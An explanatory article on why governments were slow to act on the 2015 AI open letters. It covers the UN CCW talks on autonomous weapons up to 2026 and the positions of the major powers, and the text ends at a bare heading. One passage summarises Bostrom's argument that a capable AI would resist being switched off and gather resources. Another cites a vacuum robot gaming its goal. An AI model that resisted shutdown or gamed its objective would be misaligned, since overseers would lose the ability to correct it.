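# Why governments were slow to act on AI experts' warnings in 2015

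## What did AI scientists warn governments about in 2015?

In 2015, thousands of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers signed two open letters hosted by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. The January letter called for research to ensure that increasingly capable AI systems do what people want, and the July letter called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Governments held expert meetings and workshops and published reports in 2015 and 2016, but adopted almost no binding rules.

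The two letters concerned different dangers, and the signatories wanted different things done. This difference matters a good deal for any judgement that governments were slow. The letters are easy to confuse because the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, signed both.

### What AI could do in 2015

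Progress was easiest to measure in image recognition. On the standard test, ImageNet, a program gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to, and its error rate is the share of photographs for which all five are wrong. In February 2015, a team at Microsoft Research reported an error rate of 4.94% in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). The winning entry in 2014 had an error rate of 6.66%, and the reported rate for a person was 5.1%. The margin over people was small and the test was narrow, but no program had beaten people on it before.

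The method behind the result, deep learning, trains large networks of simple computing units on many examples, so that programmers don't have to write rules by hand. The Bloomberg article *Why 2015 Was a Breakthrough Year in Artificial Intelligence* (Clark, 2015) reported that deep learning had become cheap because of more powerful cloud computing, larger datasets and free software tools, and that Google had gone from using it sporadically in 2012 to using it in thousands of projects. DeepMind, a laboratory Google had bought, published a program that learned to play many old Atari video games without instructions. *The Top A.I. Breakthroughs of 2015* (Mallah, 2015) described robots at Berkeley that learned by practice to screw caps on bottles. By 2016, Ford, Tesla, Uber, Baidu and Google's parent company were all testing self-driving prototypes on public roads, according to Fortune's *Why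 Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (2016).

Mallah stressed that each of these systems was still quite narrow. None was anything like a general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. A program that had mastered a tennis video game could learn the next game a little faster, and that counted as a notable step towards generality.

AI scientists were alarmed partly because progress looked likely to sustain itself. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the research agenda that accompanied the January letter, described a cycle in which a technique leaves the laboratory and starts to earn money, even small improvements become worth large sums, and those sums pay for more research. Scientists were also alarmed because a machine that can recognise and avoid a pedestrian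 has most of the capabilities it would need to target a person.

### The warnings before the letters

Both worries were in print by May 2014, when Hawking and Russell wrote *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (2014) with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek for the Independent, a British newspaper. Prompted by a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine, they warned that militaries were considering weapons that choose and eliminate their own targets. In the medium term, they wrote, AI might bring great wealth and great dislocation, and later, machines might improve their own design until they outsmarted people. They argued that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on whether anyone can control it at all. They complained that hardly anybody outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research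 on the question.

Two months later the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about that distant risk. Bostrom argued that once machines reach human level, far more capable ones would probably follow soon, and that they would be very hard to control. The argument does not depend on the machine being malicious or conscious. If engineers give a very capable system a task, and it picks whatever actions best complete that task, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because the task would then go unfinished. It has a similar reason to gather information, money or computing power, since these help with almost any task. Below, "long-run risk" means the possibility that future AI far more capable than people escapes human control or causes a catastrophe.

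In April 2015, Russell spoke about autonomous weapons to diplomats meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty that had hosted talks on the subject since 2014. In May, the journal Nature published *Robotics: Ethics of artificial intelligence* (2015), in which four researchers described their concerns about intelligent machines. In his section, Russell urged colleagues to take a position on autonomous weapons, as physicists had done on nuclear weapons.

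### The January letter

The January letter grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. The institute brought together AI builders from companies and universities, economists, lawyers and ethicists. It kept the press out so that people could speak candidly, according to its notice of the *AI conference* (2015). The letter appeared about a week later. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University counted over 70 signatories on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The number later passed 8,000, and the letter's web page now shows 11,251.

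The signatories included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's head of research, Facebook's head of AI, the president of the main American AI association, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the pioneers of deep learning. Bostrom and other researchers who worked full-time on long-run risk also signed.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mild. It runs to a few paragraphs, most of them about the field's progress and how large the benefits could be. The letter recommends "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial", and does not mention catastrophe, extinction or any government. It also ran as a letter to the editor of AI Magazine, which suggests it was meant for other AI researchers. Its mildness is probably a large part of why such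 a wide range of people signed it, since a company executive and a philosopher worried about human extinction could both agree that AI should do what people want.

In the attached agenda, Russell and colleagues divided the technical work into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. Validity means choosing requirements that capture what people actually want. In their example of a badly chosen requirement, a robot vacuum cleaner told to pick up as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps out its container and cleans up the same dirt. Security covers attacks by outsiders, and control covers a person's ability to correct a system after it has started running. A system proven to meet its requirements can still behave badly, either because the real world doesn't match the assumptions in the proof or because the requirements are wrong.

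The agenda first discusses these problems as they arise in self-driving cars, then as they might arise in general AI. The three authors wrote that researchers' estimates of the chance of achieving general AI varied widely, and they quoted an earlier panel of AI scientists that had been sceptical, on the whole, about a runaway "intelligence explosion". They argued only that few people could be confident the chance was negligible, because experts had been wrong about such things before. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the greatest nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the chain reaction. In their view, a non-negligible chance of general AI was enough to justify a modest investment in safety research, much as a non-negligible chance of a house fire justifies home insurance.

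This argument for a research budget seems hard to fault, but it is much less useful to a minister than to a scientist. It supports spending a little on research as insurance, but offers no way to decide how much more to spend or what signs should prompt a government to go beyond research.

### The July letter

The July letter was Russell's idea, according to the American public radio network NPR (2015). Russell recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2022 article for Issues in Science and Technology, that the April meeting in Geneva had convinced him that slide presentations would not win the argument. He and Toby Walsh, an Australian AI professor, announced the letter on 28 July at the field's main international conference, in Buenos Aires.

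The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) opened by claiming that the deployment of autonomous weapons was "practically if not legally" feasible "within years, not decades". Russell thought so because the necessary capabilities already existed separately. Quadcopters of every size could provide movement, software in experimental cars could track people and vehicles in video, programs made tactical decisions in video games, and remotely piloted drones carried lethal weapons. Reliability was less of an obstacle than in a car, because an army can accept a weapon that works 80% of the time, or send three in case some fail.

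Other people gave very different dates. Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that Human Rights Watch and other supporters of a ban were telling diplomats the weapons might arrive in 20 to 30 years. He added that robotics colleagues had told him "18 months, tops" and that Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some autonomy was "probably achievable now" in some situations. Officials could therefore hear from supporters of a ban either that the matter was urgent or that they had decades to act.

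The phrase "if not legally" refers to international humanitarian law, which requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians and to weigh the military gain against the likely harm to bystanders. In *What if*, an essay for the World Economic Forum, Russell (2015) wrote that AI at the time certainly could not make those judgements. The signatories thought that weapons able to find and kill people were imminent, but there was no guarantee that these weapons would choose lawful targets.

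The signatories worried more about an arms race than about targeting mistakes. They wrote that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous ones need no rare materials, so the signatories expected every significant military to mass-produce them. The weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The letter called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the cheap assault rifle found in wars everywhere. The signatories were also open about some professional self-interest, as they feared a public backlash against AI as a whole if it became known for killing people.

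These weapons are frightening because they are cheap and made from ordinary parts, but this also makes a ban harder to police. Russell answered in the World Economic Forum essay that chemical and biological weapons raise the same difficulty, and that treaties have still largely stopped their large-scale production. This is a fair reply, though it shows only that a ban can work with such technologies, not that this one would.

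Counts of the signatures vary, mostly because people went on signing for years. At the launch, CSER reported over 1,000 AI and robotics researchers in *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015). A day later, Tegmark reported over 1,700 researchers and over 11,000 other people in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), including 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations. A copy circulated by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2015) has 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. Russell's count in 2022 was 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others, and the Future of Life Institute page now lists 34,378 signatures in total. The relevant figure for what governments heard from experts in 2015 is between one and three thousand researchers. The larger totals consist mostly of members of the public.

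### What the proposed ban would have covered

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. UN documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems". Russell compared such a weapon to a chess program, which people write and start but which chooses its own moves in positions its programmers never saw. The July letter gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who fit a description. It explicitly excluded cruise missiles, and drones for which a person makes every targeting decision.

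The signatories asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", and both qualifications narrow the request. The word "offensive" allows defences such as automatic anti-missile systems. Russell told Communications of the ACM (2015), a computing magazine, that nobody was trying to ban these because they don't kill anyone. "Meaningful human control" is the proposed standard that a person must have real control over each attack. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, coined the phrase, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. States have never agreed on exactly what it means. It might mean that a person approves every shot (a human "in the loop"), that a person watches and can step in (a human "on the loop"), or something else.

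Russell told NPR that South Korea already had sentry robots in the Demilitarized Zone that could track a person from two miles away and shoot accurately. The same robot could be an ordinary weapon or an autonomous one, because a switch set whether it waited for a human to approve the shot or fired by itself.

The letter's organisers knew that the boundary between autonomous and other weapons was unclear, and chose not to define it more precisely. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that there were "many shades of grey", that some existing "fire and forget" missiles already sounded rather autonomous, and that a vague text would leave diplomats room to bargain. This was a sensible negotiating tactic, but it also let governments write their own definitions. Britain reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that can grasp a commander's higher-level intent, and classed most of what other countries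 call autonomous weapons as merely "automated". In evidence to a House of Lords committee, published as the UK Parliament's *Artificial intelligence in weapons systems* (2023), Russell pointed out that this definition would let Britain renounce autonomous weapons while giving up only weapons that may never exist.

### What each letter asked of governments

The July letter mentions no state or institution, but the ban it sought on a class of weapons would require a treaty, and the organisers said so. Walsh hoped that the letter would "spur the UN to get a ban in place", and pointed to the existing ban on blinding laser weapons as the model. Given that request, it is fair to call governments slow if they failed to negotiate a treaty or even to agree to start. No country could meet the request alone, because one state could renounce the weapons but could not stop an arms race.

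The January letter gave governments much less to do. It contains no request for regulation, no deadline and no sum of money. The attached agenda discusses who should be liable when a self-driving car kills someone, suggests that governments might set up expert panels, and mentions a proposal for a federal robotics commission in the United States, but these are topics for study. The closest thing to a request for public money is the "modest investment" in safety research, which companies or private donors could also provide.

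The agenda also lists autonomous weapons among its research topics. Under that topic, Russell and colleagues asked in January whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, and whether such a ban could "practically be enforced". In the July letter, Russell and Tegmark called for the ban, though the definition was still unsettled. The two positions are consistent, since people often have to act before the research is done. Still, a government that wanted to delay could quote the scientists' own questions, and holding another round of expert meetings would look like taking their advice. More study was roughly what the January signatories had asked for on long-run risk, but it didn't meet the July signatories' request for a weapons ban.

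## Why did the UN talks on autonomous weapons produce no rules?

The ban that the July signatories wanted needed a treaty, and in 2015 governments were discussing autonomous weapons mainly at the CCW in Geneva. Its member states held a five-day meeting of experts in April and a two-day annual meeting in November, but on this subject they decided only to hold another meeting of experts. Eleven years later there are still no rules. In 2015, hardly any governments were asking for a ban. The CCW also works by consensus, so any one member can stop a decision. This is the usual explanation for the lack of rules, and it mattered a great deal by the 2020s, but it explains less about 2015.

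### How the CCW makes a rule

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework treaty. Its rules on particular weapons are in protocols, separate agreements attached to the main text. There are five, and News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers among their subjects. A ban on autonomous weapons would have been a sixth protocol.

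Work towards a protocol begins at the annual meeting of the member states, which numbered 121 in mid-2015. There, diplomats agree on a mandate that sets the topic, length and permitted outcome of the following year's talks. For 2015 they had chosen a weak mandate, for an informal meeting of experts. According to the text on the website of the UN's disarmament office, UNODA, delegates could spend up to five days discussing "questions related to emerging technologies" in this area, after which the chair would write a report on his own responsibility. Governments do not adopt this kind of report and are not bound by it, so the next year's delegates can repeat the same discussion.

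Campaigners wanted the next stage, a Group of Governmental Experts, which any interested state can join and which governments expect to produce a concrete result. The CCW had used these groups for two decades on subjects including landmines and cluster munitions, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2015). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so she was hardly neutral, but her report records what each delegation said, including those that disagreed with her. The campaign hoped for a formal group in 2016, so that the CCW's five-yearly review conference could open negotiations on a protocol that December.

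The member states take each of these decisions by consensus, so a single objection blocks a decision. An opponent of a ban can therefore refuse when states choose the kind of meeting, when the group settles its recommendations, when a conference considers whether to negotiate, and again when the negotiators have a text. Mandates also run out. If states can't agree on a new one, the talks stop, which hurts only the supporters of a ban, so they have good reason to accept almost any mandate on offer. An opponent may not even need to object aloud, because a chair who wants agreement will drop wording he expects it to refuse. According to an Associated Press report, any deal in the CCW is likely to rest on "the lowest common denominator".

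The CCW's consensus rule has some merit. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to the CCW, and they would probably be less willing to discuss their weapons in a body that could outvote them. A ban made without them would not cover several of the armies most able to build autonomous weapons.

### What governments did in 2015

Representatives of 90 countries met in Geneva from 13 to 17 April 2015 and heard presentations from 30 invited speakers, including Russell. In the opening debate, 32 countries spoke. Wareham counts 18 that showed interest in meaningful human control, although her list has 19 names. The interest was wide but shallow. France found the phrase too vague, India said its doubts about it had deepened, and the United States preferred to talk about human judgement. Pakistan, which wanted a ban, was "equally confused". China warned the others not to assume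 that silent countries were in favour.

Only eight countries supported a ban. Cuba, Ecuador, Pakistan and the Holy See (the Vatican's government) repeated their earlier calls for one, and Bolivia, Ghana and Palestine joined them for the first time. The eighth, Egypt, was absent that week. Croatia, Ireland and Sri Lanka wanted to keep a ban as an option. The United States and Israel were the only countries to say openly that they might acquire fully autonomous weapons one day. Canada, France, Japan and Britain said they had no plans ever to acquire them, but none of the four would support a ban or any other new law.

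On the last day, 28 states discussed what to do next. None opposed further talks, but they disagreed about the form. At least a dozen states, including Austria, Germany, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Pakistan, wanted a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Britain preferred another informal meeting, France wanted to renew the mandate as it stood, and India was "cautious" about a formal group. Russia did not say whether it would support one. The United States was flexible about the format but said that many questions remained open, since this was only the CCW's ninth day on the subject. Sierra Leone had already asked that the next meeting produce something instead of discussing the same issues again.

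The July letter came out three months later, and the member states held their annual meeting on 12 and 13 November. *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*, a report by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, lists eleven governments that called for a formal group at that meeting. China was one of them, though in April it had asked only for more discussion. New Zealand and South Korea wanted a stronger mandate but didn't specify its form. Russia argued that an official format was premature because states were dealing with a "virtual technology" that had no working models.

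Countries at the meeting agreed to hold another five-day informal session in April 2016. Its mandate was essentially the same as in the two previous years, except that the experts could now agree, by consensus, on recommendations for the review conference in December 2016. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots complained about the CCW's usual "go slow and aim low" approach.

The lack of working models was a weak argument for Russia to make against a formal group, which would only have studied the question more thoroughly. States can study a weapon that nobody has built yet. It would have been a better reason for not adopting a final text. But under the consensus rule one firm objection was enough to block the group, so Russian diplomats did not have to persuade anyone. Russia may not have been the only obstacle, as India and Britain had shown little enthusiasm for a formal group in April.

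### The dispute over definitions

Many delegations also said they could not regulate a weapon they had not defined. In November 2015, France, Israel, Italy, Spain and the United States proposed that the next talks focus on definitions or common understandings. The chair devoted all of 12 April 2016 to the question. In *Report on Activities*, her account of that third meeting, Wareham (2016) quotes the British view that "it is too soon to ban something we cannot define".

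A government could delay the talks almost indefinitely by refusing to negotiate without an agreed definition of autonomous weapons while offering none of its own. An informal meeting could not adopt a binding definition, so delegates left the question unresolved and took it up again the following year. Governments also had an interest in the answer, since the definition would determine which of their own weapons a ban covered. India's delegation called the proposed definitions "self-serving" because, it said, their proponents wanted either to prohibit the weapons or to whitewash them. India, China and Russia all declined to offer a definition.

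The British case is odd because Britain had a definition and had brought a three-page statement explaining it. This narrow definition covered only machines able to understand what a commander intends and why. British delegates had told the 2015 meeting that such weapons did not exist and might never exist, so a ban would have covered no existing weapons. A definition based on selecting and attacking targets would have brought the discussion much closer to weapons armies already had.

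Russell told the diplomats in April 2015 that defining autonomy was "straight-forward" and should not stand in the way of an agreement. He thought experts could examine a weapon's software or hardware and decide whether it allowed meaningful human control. He was right about the core of the definition. In 2016 the Dutch, Swiss and Japanese delegations, none of which supported a ban, all described a weapon that picks its target and attacks without a person making the decision, which is close to what the scientists meant.

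The difficulty was deciding which borderline weapons counted as autonomous. A speaker from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told the 2015 meeting that weapons able to select targets without human intervention already existed. At the end of the same week, Germany's delegation said it was common ground that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist. They could both be right only if they were using different definitions. The research agenda that Russell co-wrote in January 2015 had listed the definition of autonomy as an open question. Inspecting a weapon would not always have settled whether it was autonomous either. An inspector examining the South Korean sentry robot and its switch would have learned what the machine could do but not how soldiers would use it.

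The governments had a point that the boundary was unsettled, but they were wrong to treat this as a reason not to start. Gro Nystuen, one of the invited experts in 2016, said that states usually agree on the definition of a weapon at the end of treaty negotiations, and that some treaties never define their weapons exhaustively. This makes sense, because much of the bargaining is over where to draw the line. Egypt's delegation also reasonably asked why, if everyone agreed that the weapons did not exist, it was difficult to ban them before they did.

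Events in 2026 partly tested whether the lack of an agreed definition was the main obstacle. In early September the formal group adopted its final report by consensus, and The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* reported that 128 states had agreed on a text defining the weapons. Eleven weeks later the member states met and still could not agree to negotiate a treaty, which suggests that the main obstacle lay elsewhere. This evidence is limited, because the states had left open whether any rules based on the text would be binding. According to РБК-Україна's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, a Ukrainian news report, American and Russian delegates had also spent about 15 hours amending the draft, and had removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. The states may have reached agreement partly by leaving out what divided them. Even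 so, the treaty's opponents kept their position after they could no longer argue that the weapons were undefined.

### Fourteen days in three years

The American delegation's count in April 2015 was correct. The CCW's first meeting on autonomous weapons lasted four days in May 2014, and the second and third lasted five days each. That made nine days of dedicated talks by the end of 2015 and fourteen by the end of 2016. The CCW's annual meetings added little time. In November 2015, governments had two days to discuss autonomous weapons, incendiary weapons, mines and the bombing of towns. Human Rights Watch had asked for three to four weeks of formal work in 2016 alone.

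The shortage of discussion is hard to accept as a reason for delay, because the same governments had set the number of days. Fourteen days would probably not have been enough to write a treaty from nothing, but it seems ample for deciding whether to begin. Even after more than a decade of preparation, seven countries proposed in October 2026 to draft a protocol in 25 days of negotiations within a single year, while the Peruvian diplomat preparing the mandate suggested 15 days in each of two years, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026).

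Later sessions depended on funding. The 2021 review conference gave the formal group ten days for the following year, but only "finances permitting", according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021). Poorer countries also had trouble paying to attend, and in 2015 Zambia's delegation asked for funds so that more states could take part. A lack of money can shorten a session or keep a small delegation at home, but it doesn't explain why governments would not use the ten days they had to negotiate, since a day of negotiation presumably costs about as much as a day of discussion.

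Disputes over procedure also used up time. In November 2024, Russia would agree to confirm the annual meeting's rules of procedure only if the meeting restricted the role of observers, so the member states had to meet informally (Varella, 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*). Reaching Critical Will reported that the 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and that delegates skipped the general debate.

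### From the formal group to the 2026 conference

The campaigners got their formal group, a year late. At the April 2016 meeting 94 countries took part, most of those that spoke supported a Group of Governmental Experts, and none spoke against the idea in the opening debate. The chair, the German ambassador Michael Biontino, still needed four drafts and three rounds of off-the-record consultations to get an agreed recommendation. The need for consensus weakened its wording. States "may decide to establish" a group, which would then explore "possible recommendations on options". The delegates settled on "appropriate human involvement", which Wareham called awkward, as a compromise between the scientists' "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Russia's delegation repeated that formal talks were premature but let the recommendation through, on the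 understanding that it did not prejudge the review conference. In December 2016 the conference set up the group.

Formal status did not lead to negotiations. At the review conference in December 2021, most states wanted to start work on binding rules. Human Rights Watch mainly blamed Russia, the United States, India and Israel for preventing this. The United States had proposed two years of work on a non-binding code of conduct, but few states supported the idea. The conference gave the group ten days of meetings, with a mandate to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. The Swiss delegation, also speaking for Germany, regretted that some countries had misused the consensus rule to block change, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

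In 2023 the member states went a little further and told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", by consensus and without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The result was the text agreed in September 2026.

The next review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a treaty negotiated within a year. The conference president told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and the states chose a softer verb, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument over two years, and the group of experts will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*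 (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

Governments have made some progress since 2021, but not much. In 2021 they had agreed to develop "possible measures", and they have now agreed to develop an instrument and set a date for it. After twelve years of meetings, they still have not decided whether it will be legally binding.

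### Did the consensus rule cause the delay?

If the CCW had decided by majority vote, the scientists would still not have got their ban in 2015. Eight states had supported one by April, and China, Zambia and Zimbabwe also called for one in November, but most states had not said what they wanted. A proposal for a formal group might well have won a vote that November, since Reaching Critical Will describes only Russia as arguing against it. So the consensus rule probably delayed the campaign by about a year, but the ban failed for lack of support.

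Support for a ban grew slowly at first. By April 2016 the campaign counted 14 states in favour. In 2018, 26 of the 88 states at the talks wanted a complete ban, according to Meduza's *Сторонники запрета боевых роботов не получили поддержки в ООН* (2018). At that meeting France and Germany proposed a political declaration on the human role in using these weapons, which would have been much weaker than a treaty. Russia was ready to accept it, but the proposal did not get enough support either.

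The majority later changed sides, at least on the milder question of whether to negotiate binding rules, which could restrict some weapons and ban others. By August 2026, 66 of the CCW's 128 members had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to a briefing by Stop Killer Robots (2026). At the November conference, nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules, Mother Jones reported. With a majority in favor, the consensus rule did decide the outcome. These numbers may overstate how firm the support was, though, because a government can safely call for a treaty when it knows someone else will block it.

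The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so no single country can stop it. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution provided for consultations in New York but not for treaty negotiations because, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024), a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. The voting rules did not force the resolution's supporters to give way, since they had far more votes than they needed. They apparently cared more about keeping the United States involved than about starting negotiations without it.

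Governments have also made weapons treaties outside the CCW, where its consensus rule does not apply, after failing inside it. In 1996 the CCW's first review conference adopted only a weak protocol on landmines. Canada's government then invited willing states to negotiate separately, in what became known as the Ottawa Process, and they had the Mine Ban Treaty by 1997. In 2006 the CCW failed to deal with cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Norway's government then began the Oslo Process, and states concluded the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. Wareham, who tells this history in a footnote, calls the CCW a useful "incubator" for both treaties.

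Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons knew they could pursue a treaty outside the CCW. The campaign said in 2016 that it backed a formal group "but not at any cost", and named talks in another forum as the alternative. Mexico's delegation also said that negotiations need not take place in the CCW. But only 14 states favoured a ban, and no government led separate talks as Canada and Norway had done before. The small concessions in Geneva, a new clause one year and a formal group the next, probably also gave supporters a reason to stay.

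The route also suits autonomous weapons less well. Landmines and cluster munitions were already killing civilians, so each army that gave them up reduced the danger. In 2015 most governments held that autonomous weapons did not exist, and a treaty among states with no plans to build them would have changed little at first. The July signatories mainly feared an arms race that any major military power could start, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. Campaigners replied in 2021 that willing states could agree first and then pressure the rest, an approach that Stern judged had largely worked for landmines. It could work again, but it would take years and depend on the military powers caring what other states think.

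The talks required consensus, so any government could block a binding treaty. RBC-Ukraine reported that in November 2026 the Russian delegation led the resistance and stalled from the start, but that South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a non-binding agreement. If Russia had dropped its objections, these governments would have had to block the treaty themselves or accept it.

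## Why did the leading military powers refuse a ban?

According to Wareham, no government at the April 2015 meeting said that it was developing autonomous weapons or that its armed forces would need them. A ban therefore seemed to require them to give up little. Most military powers still didn't support one, and the usual explanation is that their armies expected the weapons to be useful and feared that rivals would build them first. This explanation fits the United States fairly well, but it fits Britain and several other American allies less well because they said they didn't want the weapons. It is harder to tell whether it fits China, whose delegates sounded worried about the weapons in April and questioned the arguments against a ban.

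### What each power said

The American delegation avoided taking a side. In *U.S. Opening Statement at the CCW Informal Meeting of Experts*, its head, Meier (2015), called it "premature" to decide where the talks should lead and said that Pentagon policy "neither encourages nor prohibits" developing the weapons. In *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, Meier (2016) explained that his government disliked the phrase "meaningful human control" because it was subjective and because people control a weapon throughout its development and use, not only at the moment of attack. The American alternative, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is looser. A commander could presumably meet it by launching a well-tested weapon in suitable conditions, even if nobody approved each target.

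Israel went further and asked other countries to keep "an open mind" about the benefits of autonomous weapons. Its delegates argued that careful use might improve compliance with the laws of war. They also argued that the weapons would not really make decisions, because people would design them, program them and choose to use them. By this reasoning almost any weapon is under human judgment, so requiring human judgment would rule out very little.

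Britain's delegates thought the weapons might never exist. They listed ten questions that their targeting staff work through before a strike, and said that a machine able to answer them was beyond even the technology envisaged for the future. According to The Independent's *UK government backs international development of 'killer robots' at UN*, a Foreign Office spokesperson gave a different reason that week, saying that existing international humanitarian law was sufficient.

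Russian delegates said little in favour of the weapons. They spoke of the "unacceptability of losing control" and wanted the human role to grow as weapons became more autonomous. But they feared that new criteria outside existing law would open a "Pandora's box" of political bias. They also called it premature to discuss transparency measures. They doubted that countries developing the technology would disclose much, given their commercial interests and desire to keep a competitive advantage.

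China sounded much more like the campaigners. Its delegates called the prospect of "cold-blooded killing" by machines worrisome and said it was better to take precautions than to deal with the aftermath. They warned that countries without the weapons would become the victims, and would not assume that existing law covered such weapons. When two invited lawyers argued against a ban, China asked them what disadvantages a ban would have, though it did not call for one itself that week. But in December, the American deputy defence secretary said China was investing heavily in robotics and autonomy. A government that expects a rival to win an arms race has good reason both to be open to a ban and to keep investing until there is one.

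### What American policy allowed

The policy Meier referred to was Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued on 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban. The group's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) noted that no other country had announced a policy on fully autonomous weapons.

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) requires only the Pentagon's ordinary approval for some weapons. These include semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets. If an unmanned aircraft carrying one loses contact with its operator, the weapon must not pick new targets by itself. Ordinary approval is also enough for autonomous weapons that defend a base or a crewed vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that a person supervises the weapons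 and they don't select people as targets. The same goes for autonomous electronic jamming of enemy equipment.

Any other autonomous weapon, including one that hunts for people, needs approval from two under secretaries and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer. All three must approve it before formal development and again before troops receive it. They must check, among other things, that commanders can exercise appropriate judgment, that the weapon will break off or ask for human input if it can't finish an attack in the intended time, and that outsiders can't easily take control of it. Testing must be realistic and allow for what an enemy might do, and lawyers must review the weapon. If the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary can waive everything except the legal review.

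The American military could therefore legally develop the armed quadcopters in the July letter if it obtained three signatures. Gubrud (2012), writing for a group of scientists who wanted a ban, interpreted the directive in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* as a presumption that the United States would go ahead and use such weapons. Meier's "neither encourages nor prohibits" seems closer to the text, since the extra approvals are a real obstacle. But the Pentagon wrote the directive for itself and could change it without asking anyone, so it offered little reassurance to Russia or China. The Pentagon kept the "human judgment" standard when it reissued the directive in January 2023.

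### The Third Offset

While American diplomats were calling the talks premature, the Pentagon was planning to rely much more on autonomy. On 15 November 2014 the defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced an innovation programme that would draw on robotics and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hagel Unveils Defense Innovation Initiative*. The programme became known as the Third Offset, because an "offset" uses better technology to make up for an enemy's strengths, so that the United States doesn't have to match its numbers. The first offset relied on battlefield nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second on precision-guided weapons from the 1970s.

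The deputy secretary, Robert Work, ran the programme and explained it to a Washington audience on 14 December 2015, less than five months after the July letter. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*, Work (2015) said that the United States had been the only military superpower for 25 years, but that Russia had annexed Crimea, China was building islands in the South China Sea, and both were spending heavily to match American guided weapons. The Pentagon planned to respond with AI. Work wanted learning machines that could spot warning signs in large amounts of data and respond to attacks at machine speed, software to help commanders decide, wearable electronics for soldiers, drones that fight alongside crewed aircraft, and "semi-autonomous weapons" that could withstand jamming and hacking. When he summarised the list a few minutes later, he called the last item "autonomous weapons".

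Work also said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, except in defending against very fast attacks, as Israel's Iron Dome does. Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and ignores those that will hit empty ground. The July signatories didn't want to ban this kind of defence either.

The sums were modest by Pentagon standards. Work had told the audience to expect something like $12 to $15 billion in the 2017 budget, without saying how many years this covered. Inside Defense reported that the actual request was $3.6 billion for 2017 and $18 billion over five years. The 2017 figure was about 5% of the Pentagon's research and development request. Gady (2016) listed $3 billion each for human-machine collaboration and teaming and for undersea warfare in the five-year total, although more than $6 billion was classified. The public figures suggest that the Pentagon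 expected to need weapons close to the boundary, which a treaty with an unclear boundary might have banned, but they don't suggest a crash programme to build the weapons the scientists feared.

### A two-state example

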